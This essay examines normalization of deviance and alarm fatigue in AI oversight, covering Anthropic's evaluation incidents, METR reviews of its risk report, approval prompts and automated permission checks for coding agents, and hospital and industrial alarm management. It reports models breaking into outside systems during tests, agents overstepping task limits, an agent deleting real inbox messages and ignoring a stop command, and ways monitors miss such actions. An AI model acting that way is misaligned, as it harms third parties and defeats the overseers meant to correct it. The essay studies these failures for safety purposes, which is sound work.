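Nobody at Anthropic knew about the anomaly for those 72 days, so the delay is evidence of poor monitoring, not of acceptance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the tip and other cases, some of them on US government websites, had "minimal real-world impact". That seems to be true, but the tip had little impact because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control happened to catch it. NASA's managers also judged foam strikes by how little damage they had done so far, before a larger piece of foam struck the shuttle.

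Although the impact was small, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Bot Mutiny adds that the company must confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour before restoring access. Outsiders can use that condition to apply the test again later. The design will have changed if access returns after a trial in which the monitors caught planted examples, but if it returns only because several months have passed quietly, the company will have moved a limit because of good luck.

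### Flags that reviewers dismissed

The best evidence in the other direction also comes from Anthropic. Its automatic monitors flag training environments that look faulty, and a person then decides whether each flag is right. The company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

This could be alarm fatigue, normalization, or both. Anthropic wrote that its checking system was "under strain" by spring 2026 because the company was producing environments faster than ever. A reviewer with too many flags may close them quickly, as an overworked security analyst does. But a reviewer might also look closely at an environment, see that a model could cheat in it, and decide that this much cheating was tolerable because the previous model had turned out fine. That would be much closer to what happened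 with the O-rings. Researchers could tell the two apart by reading what reviewers wrote when they dismissed flags and measuring how long they took, but Anthropic has published neither the notes nor the times.

Its remedies cover both possibilities. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which would help against normalization, and it expects to make the flags more precise, which would help against alarm fatigue. The August post doesn't include the number of flags reviewers dismissed or the share dismissed by mistake. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the mistakes were ordinary human error, as three wrong dismissals out of 2,000 would be, or whether the human check had stopped working, as 300 would indicate.

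There are too many signals for people to examine most of them. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for possible internet access, and a second pass, by Claude, found the four break-ins that the company already knew of and nothing else as serious. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to check the flagged records. With so few real cases among them, it was reasonable to use a model to sort them, but the claim to have found nothing else as serious rests on one Claude model's reading of what other models had done.

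### Known flaws that got worse

When Anthropic studied the four break-ins in September, it found two recurring faults. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and they continued with their task even though it could do harm. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model.

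This looks like the first part of Vaughan's sequence. Engineers see a flaw, record it, judge it tolerable and go ahead, and the flaw then returns in a worse form. Anthropic concluded that these were not a new kind of failure. Its checks before release had not shown that the problem could be this severe.

The company's next steps fit the sequence less well. In July it had said that the break-ins were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation, called the behaviour misalignment, meaning that the models had not acted as their makers intended, and said it should not have relied so much on the models' own explanations. In normalization, reviewing an anomaly again tends to make it seem more acceptable, but here it made the break-ins seem less acceptable.

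The limit could still slip. Anthropic built a simulation of the most serious case and ran several models through it. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer ones did so about 30 per cent of the time. Thirty per cent looks like success next to 80, just as 0.04 inches of erosion may have looked reassuring next to 0.053. But the original standard was that a model should not attack strangers' computers at all. Anthropic calls the newer rates concerning and warns that simulations may not predict what models do in the real world. It also notes that the models it sells have safeguards that it switched off for these tests. To test for normalization, one would need to know whether anyone inside the company had written down, before the result came in, what rate would be too high to release.

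### Ratings and thresholds

AI companies also publish formal limits, which are easier to compare over time. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. Meanwhile, its staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than any its earlier ratings had covered.

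A company can honestly raise a risk rating and still be normalizing the risk, as NASA did when it recorded each rise in risk before accepting it. It matters more whether a higher rating requires anyone to act. If "low" and "very low" lead to the same decisions, the rating can rise one step at a time, with a well-argued document for each step, without changing what the company does.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. An update can tighten, loosen or clarify a threshold, so the word "updated" alone isn't evidence for or against normalization. Loosening a threshold would meet the test for normalization if a result had come close to the old threshold and the company gave no new reason to think that result was safe.

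METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's case on AI research with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if people recognize when it has been crossed. If a company can argue each time that its models are near the threshold but not past it, the threshold works like the 0.090-inch limit on erosion, which lasted until a ring exceeded it and then did not stop anything.

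METR judges that a crossing is plausible but not certain, so this isn't a demonstrated case of normalization. Still, it may be the part of Anthropic's published material that an outside investigator should examine first.

In a second METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that there was a low risk of a model causing catastrophic harm by acting against its makers' intentions. This was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

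If they are right, the models' limited abilities are the main safety margin, and that margin shrinks with each new model. Suppose a company releases five models without a catastrophe. Its staff may come to credit the monitoring, when in fact none of the five could have done much harm. The sixth might be able to, and the first five releases would be no evidence about it.

### Staff who doubt their own models

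In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Of her more than two dozen sources, some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that profit would take priority over safety.

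The story is evidence both for and against normalization. Staff who had come to regard uncontrollable models as ordinary would have had nothing to tell a reporter, so some are plainly still alarmed. But Thiokol's engineers were alarmed too. Normalization requires only that decision-makers can answer objections with reasons the organization finds acceptable. When staff say that executives are out of touch, they are describing the same gap that Vaughan found between the engineers and the top of NASA, though NASA's staff were less likely to put it that way at the time.

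The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are a small part of two large companies. Worried people are also more likely to speak to a reporter. The story is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but weak evidence of how common they are.

In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These replies describe limits that are getting stricter, but they are also promises that the companies have yet to test on a model that is ready to sell. The pressure to sell is considerable, and Anthropic had by then become a publicly traded company.

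According to Mills, staff were also debating whether to keep the most powerful models for the companies' own use. That would be a less obvious way to relax a limit. Suppose a company's rule is not to release a model until it can control it. If it finds that it can't, and uses the model for its own research instead, it has technically kept its rule, but thousands of copies of a model it can't control are running on its computers. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

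If either company does release one of these models, an outsider would want to know what the company learned about it between the staff's objections and the release. The same question applies to the launch of Challenger. Thiokol's engineers asked for a limit of 53°F, and the company dropped it a few hours later, although only the mood of the meeting had changed.

### What outsiders cannot see

Vaughan could apply her idea to NASA because a presidential commission had obtained the paperwork and the National Archives kept it. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records. The METR researchers who reviewed the misalignment section worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. But they read the company's argument without the records behind it, and at NASA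 the problem was hardest to see in the summaries sent to senior officials.

Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors speed up, which is plausible, since the assessment was about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and listed what it had to leave out, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

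Outsiders also lack an agreed way to measure the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on a safety benchmark because it is safe or because its training taught it to pass. This matters because the test depends on spotting a limit that has moved. Two spacecraft engineers could measure a ring with a gauge and get the same depth. There is no such gauge for "low risk", so a company could come to use the phrase more loosely without changing its written policy and without anyone noticing, even the people who wrote the policy.

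Comparing companies is harder still, because most of the evidence here concerns Anthropic, which has published the most about its own mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes other mistakes the company disclosed in August, such as letting AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring, and repeatedly training on records of a model only pretending to share its makers' aims. The repeated training error is worth investigating, since a second occurrence shows what people did about the first. But a company that found the same errors and did not disclose them would look better than Anthropic, and one that never checked for them would look better still. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and readers of the published record could reasonably agree with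 both judgments without knowing how any competitor compares.

Some of this may change, because in September Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins independently, with access to a wide range of records and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. METR could then ask reviewers why they dismissed a flag, and find out whether anyone had objected beforehand and what answer they got.

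## Can people reliably supervise AI agents that ask for constant approval?

Supervising an AI agent often means answering its requests one at a time while trying to do other work. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands and change files on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the agent stops before such an action and shows an approval prompt that names the action, and the developer allows or refuses it. If she refuses, the agent tries another way or waits for instructions. She can also tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

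An approval prompt is an unusual alarm because manual mode raises one for every action of a certain type, whether or not anything looks wrong. Like Axelsson's detector that flags everything, it has a precision equal to the base rate of harmful actions. If an agent asks to run 1,000 commands in a week and one of them would do serious damage, the prompts have a precision of 0.1 per cent, about a tenth of the attack detector's precision in the earlier company example.

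A prompt can also be hard to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that failures of human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without being asked, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (a few cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

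### How often people say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of prompts, and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

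These figures are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, even a developer who studies each one will approve nearly all of them. She may also reject a plan because she wants a different design, not because she sees a danger. The comparison does show that users will say no when they are asked rarely and about something they have opinions on. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that users became less careful, but better agents or a change in who uses Claude Code could also explain it.

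Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. About 5 per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether, so alarm fatigue no longer applied to those users.

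Developers describe their own habits similarly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approval prompts. About 48 per cent said they read prompts carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77 per cent said they looked more closely when a prompt involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, so many developers seem to sort prompts by risk, as the Philadelphia nurses sorted alarms.

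Developers who review an agent's code carefully, or who know about security risks, don't always check its actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and have more prompts to get through.

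### A dangerous command among routine ones

Surveys show what people say they do, so Anthropic tested how people respond to approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave them to auto mode, which uses a language model to decide whether an action can go ahead.

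The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed allow a full breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's refusal rate stayed level.

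The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits approval fatigue, but fatigue during the experiment explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had refused at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and the other 874 would still have got through. Some testers may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a practice environment could do harm. Others may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, which would be a longer-term fatigue that the experiment couldn't measure.

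Even the fall in refusals within sessions might not be due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Someone who approves everything unread gets through prompts quickly, so they are more likely to reach the fiftieth. If the dangerous prompts that came late went mostly to such people, refusals would fall with the number of prompts even if no tester became less careful.

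The test may also make people look worse than they are. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, whereas a developer whose own customer database is at risk has a reason to read each command. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic published the result when it announced that the automated check would become the default, so it was also justifying a product change. Still, none of this easily explains such a large gap. If real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly 60 per cent of them.

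People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the person's bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6 per cent of these overreaches. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal.

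For another 44 participants, a language model let eight harmless actions through and prompted them about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This raised the share of prompts that involved overreach from 39 to 70 per cent, but participants refused only 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than those without the model's help. If people had been approving actions because they distrusted the prompts, this should have helped. More likely, many of them didn't mind the overreach. Thirty-seven of the 44 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Yan's measure counts that as a failure of supervision, so it probably understates how well people protected what they cared about.

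### A model of a reviewer who tires

If people tire, asking them about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. A reviewer's reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when the agent asks about it, and Turan assumed that it follows a simple rule:

> reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

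A reviewer's capacity is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. If her capacity is 25, she stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review, and then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 60 per cent at the 45th review and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onward.

Turan then compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and judged about two-thirds of them risky enough to be blocked or to need a person's approval. The set is deliberately difficult, and an ordinary day's work would contain far fewer risky actions. A guard combining fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and the simulation sent the reviewer those that scored above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through because the guard scored it too low to reach the reviewer, or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it.

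| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for fewer approvals helps only if the guard leaves out the right actions. Suppose it picked 80 of the 125 actions (64 per cent) to ask about at random. Then 36 per cent of the dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss, on average, about 36 per cent of the rest. About 59 per cent of the dangerous actions would get through (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.36), which is no better than if the guard asked about everything.

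The simulation involved no human participants, and Turan states that its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that fresh reviewers catch everything, while Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. With reviewers like those, approval prompts would offer little protection at any threshold.

Turan also found that it was hard to say which actions were dangerous. A language model judged all 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer rated 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more, but some measured failures to refuse will be disagreements about which actions should be refused.

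### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Tiredness from a long session should pass after a night's sleep, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage ("oversight degrades the overseer").

The supervisor of an AI agent must keep track of a plan with many steps while the agent produces text faster than she can read it, and she must judge each action well enough to authorize it. She can't do all of this, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep her skills sharp. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moments when she must step in.

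Mitchell and her colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies train AI models partly on people's reactions, so they may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and people will then review the agent's requests even less carefully.

Decades of research on automation support the argument about skills, but the evidence about AI agents is more limited. Much of it comes from interviews, developers' own accounts, and studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is possible, but nobody has yet shown that it occurs. A better test of lasting damage would compare developers who have supervised agents for a year with similar developers who haven't, by having both groups judge the same hundred commands first thing in the morning.

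One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. Some users do seem to be adapting. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let actions run automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every step to watching the overall direction. They were still engaged, but the records don't show whether they interrupted when it mattered.

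### What the law expects of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act is based on the assumption that people can supervise AI systems. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's output, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

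These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how often they must catch errors. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and argue that it had complied, even if they were approving 95 per cent of dangerous actions by mid-afternoon. A stop button helps only if someone presses it in time and it works. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

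The duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI in regulated products got an extra 12 months, as *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains. Most coding agents probably fall outside both groups.

Researchers have largely given up on having people approve everything an agent does. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on AI agents. The report concludes that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. Instead, people should make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, and approval requirements can loosen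 as an agent proves reliable.

An agent's approval record can be a poor guide to whether it is safe. Suppose a company stops requiring approval for an action because its staff have approved it 5,000 times without a single refusal. If they were barely reading the prompts, the record reflects their inattention as much as the agent's reliability. The company would be making the same mistake as NASA, which took safe landings as evidence that the shuttle was safe, except that here nobody may have noticed the damage.

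### The case for automated checks

The best argument for letting software review an agent's actions is that software doesn't get tired. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on without review, since developers can usually undo those edits. Most other actions go to a language model that reviews them. It receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

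Anthropic reported in March that the two passes together blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, so blocking nearly everything probably doesn't explain the check's high score in the August test. But the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The company wrote that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and recommended it mainly for people who would otherwise have turned the prompts off.

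In real use, 6.3 per cent of the manual-approval sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026 contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

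An automated check can make the remaining approval prompts far more informative. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions that would otherwise need approval, and 100 are dangerous. A check that blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of the rest would block 89 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see about 490 instead of 100,000, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. But the other 11 dangerous actions would run without review.

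### Actions that are wrong only because of whose files they touch

Those 11 could easily be 50 or more. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents were given routine maintenance jobs with loosely worded instructions. One instruction was to delete old files from a set of experiments, but it didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check allowed it.

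Across such jobs, the checks approved 54 per cent of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. They also blocked between 10 and 37 per cent of permitted actions. The researchers found no significant difference between the rates at which the checks blocked forbidden and permitted actions.

The checks did so badly mainly because they lacked information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checks missed between 8 and 26 per cent of out-of-bounds actions and blocked only 2 to 3 per cent of permitted ones. The agents proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 new runs with the limits spelled out.

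| Reviewer | What the reviewer had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Claude Code's check, in Anthropic's test | The same commands | 89% |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | Actions beyond a simple everyday task | 59.6% |
| Checks in three products, tested by Yang and colleagues | Actions that broke mostly unstated limits | 7–46% |
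| The same three checks, with the limits stated | The same actions | 74–92% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the actions differ so much. The 89 per cent and the 46 per cent are both for Claude Code. Its check is good at detecting commands that look dangerous, but much worse at detecting ordinary commands the user would not have wanted. Anthropic saw the same weakness in March. In most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

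### Who watches the checks?

An automated check is another alarm system with its own misses, and counting only those misses can make a check that has mostly stopped working look excellent. When Yang and colleagues swapped a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, into Claude Code's check, its misses fell from 10 out of 24 to one. But the new model had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the number of harmless actions the check blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

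An AI check may also make the same errors as the agent it reviews, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as both agent and check. One check also serves many users, so a dangerous command that it fails to recognize could get through for all of them, while a distracted developer misses only her own.

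When a check misses something, it raises no alert, so nobody notices, and people come to rely on the absence of alerts. The problem also exists inside AI companies, where models now do much of the supervising of other models. The Singapore Consensus warns that staff may struggle to understand and verify such a system, and lists ways of checking it among its research priorities.

In Anthropic's test, having a person review the commands that the check allowed would have made almost no difference. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them, or 5 per cent. Together, the check and a person would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89 per cent for the check alone.

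But the testers were working on unfamiliar code, so they had no information that the check lacked. A developer who asks an agent to delete old files knows whether she meant her colleague's files too, and no check can determine that from a request that doesn't mention them. The fairest comparison, which nobody seems to have run yet, would show the out-of-bounds actions from Yang and colleagues' study to the people who wrote the requests, both early in the day and after a few hundred approval prompts.

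## What reduces alarm fatigue, and what does each remedy cost?

Hospitals have repeatedly shown that they can reduce the number of alarms, but there is much less evidence that staff then respond better or that patients fare better. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies and found that most measured the number of alarms or how nurses felt. Few tracked how patients fared, and none was a large randomized trial at several hospitals. There is even less evidence from other workplaces, so the case for many remedies rests on how they should work in theory.

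### Fewer alarms

A hospital can loosen a monitor's limits, or make the monitor wait a few seconds before it sounds. Looser limits miss some patients in trouble. A delay removes only the alarms that would have stopped by themselves, but every real one arrives that much later. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates how many alarms each change could remove on one unit:

| Change | Low blood oxygen | Low blood pressure | Slow heartbeat |
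|---|---|---|---|
| Looser limits (90 to 88%, 80 to 75 mmHg, 40 to 35 beats a minute) | 30% fewer | 68% fewer | 8% fewer |
| A further 10-second delay | 42% fewer | 11% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Both | 55% fewer | 72% fewer | 97% fewer |

Many slow-heartbeat alarms were brief, so a delay worked well on them, while many blood-pressure readings fell only just below the limit. These figures are upper bounds, because some patients' oxygen levels would have kept falling after setting off an alarm at 90 per cent. The safety of the new limits is also debatable. Anaesthetists in an earlier survey thought that alarms should sound at a blood pressure of about 86 mmHg and a heart rate of about 48 beats a minute, which would produce more alarms than the unit already had.

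On a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center, audible alarms fell from an average of 12,546 a day to 1,424 (Medical Xpress, 2014). Nurses adjusted the alarm limits to each patient, and the hospital upgraded some "warning" alarms to "crisis" alarms, which require immediate action (Linson, *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*, 2014). The six-week pilot only compared the unit with itself, though, so the drop may have had other causes.

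In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues describe a randomized trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They paired eight wards and flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. On the chosen wards, staff used their daily safety meeting to discuss up to four patients whose monitors had sounded most in the previous four hours. Those patients had 135 fewer alarms per patient in the day after the meeting than in the day before it. Patients with many alarms whom nobody discussed also had 38 fewer, probably because a child who sets off a lot of alarms one day is often calmer the next. So the meetings removed about 97 alarms per patient, though in a before-and-after study all 135 would have appeared to be their effect.

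The wards as a whole had only two fewer alarms per patient per day than the comparison wards, with a margin of error from seven fewer to six more. Staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day. On a ward with about 17 patients, removing 97 daily alarms from one patient lowers the ward average by only five or six, a change the trial was too small to detect.

The most common change was to take the child off the monitor. There were 26 emergency calls for children whom staff had discussed, none related to a change in monitoring. That is reassuring, but with 580 discussions, the true rate of harmful decisions could still be about one in 190.

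Some hospitals now ask doctors to justify heart monitoring. In a randomized trial summarized by The Hospitalist, a prompt in the electronic record asked doctors to reconsider whether patients still needed it. Average monitoring time fell from 50 hours to 41.3, with no significant difference in emergencies. *Tell-a provider about tele* reports a similar fall of 19.5 per cent across a group of public hospitals. The prompt spared nurses there some alarms but added an alert for doctors, which appeared 52,682 times and was declined almost half the time. Cleveland Clinic instead wrote criteria for who should be monitored, and reported 15 per cent fewer monitored patients with no rise in cardiac adverse events.

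Removing duplicates cuts alarms, and the clinicians in Ancker's study dismissed most repeats of reminders they had already declined. But it is less safe than it seems, because merging alerts can lose detail that an investigator needs later, as it did with the scans at the supercomputing centre in Illinois.

### Do people respond better when there are fewer alarms?

The clearest test of this is discouraging. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) studied two intensive care units in Ashdod, Israel, where only doctors had been allowed to set the alarm limits on the monitors. The hospital trained the nurses and gave them that authority. Before and after the change, pairs of nursing students observed the units for half an hour at a time and recorded whether anyone reacted to each alarm, even with a glance.

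| | Children's unit, before | Children's unit, after | Adult unit, before | Adult unit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per half-hour session | 13 | 20 | 23 | 11 |
| Share of monitor alarms with any reaction | 65% | 69% | 64% | 45% |
| Average time to react | 1.8 s | 2.3 s | 3.2 s | 4.7 s |

In the adult unit the number of alarms halved, and staff reacted more slowly and to a smaller share of them. The paper's abstract gives this share as unchanged at 50 per cent, which does not match its results. In both units, more staff said afterwards that their sensitivity to alarms declined over time.

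Ron and colleagues suggest that nurses were responding more deliberately, checking a screen from a distance instead of walking to the bed. That is possible. Responses slowed by only a second or two, and the measurements leave out any reaction that took more than 20 seconds. The two rounds of observation were also about 20 months apart, and the war in Gaza had begun in between, a short distance from the hospital. The study is therefore weak evidence that the change did harm, but it doesn't support the idea that responses recover once nurses control the limits.

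*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports similarly disappointing results from an earlier project on one American unit.

Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, report much better results from Istanbul, but some of their comparison figures are suspiciously stable. They put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one intensive care unit for 15 days. Nurses' response times fell by 15 to 23 per cent, while those in three comparison units did not change. In the comparison units, the average response to a medium-priority alarm was 56.5 seconds in both rounds, with the same spread, and the average number of repeated alarms was identical to two decimal places. Two separate days of observation would hardly ever produce such matches. Even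 if the result is right, it covers only two weeks, and a checklist under a monitor is the sort of unchanging object that people stop noticing.

Packages of several measures are popular, but reviewers disagree about their value. Ferreira and colleagues favour them. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found no proof that packages work better than single measures, and little evidence about whether any improvement lasts.

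### How many alarms can one person handle?

Chemical plants and refineries have something that hospitals and security teams mostly lack, an agreed number. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide to alarm systems, known as EEMUA 191, in 1999, five years after the explosion at Milford Haven. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. A table from the control-system maker Emerson gives typical targets drawn from such guidance:

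| Measure, per operator | Target | Act if above |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | under 288 | 432 |
| Alarms per hour | under 12 | 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | under 1% | 5% |

Another manufacturer, ABB, quotes a limit from EEMUA 191 that is half as high, less than one alarm in ten minutes. These numbers are partly convention, and the trade magazine Chemical Engineering traces them largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees, but they are still useful for comparison. The San Francisco monitors made 187 sounds a day per bed, so a nurse with two patients would hear 374, well above the target for someone whose only job is to watch a plant.

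A daily average can hide a flood of alarms. The operators at Milford Haven received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes, but the plant would have met the daily target if the rest of the day had been silent. The standards therefore count floods as well, and a plant that reports only its average can look safe even if it has them.

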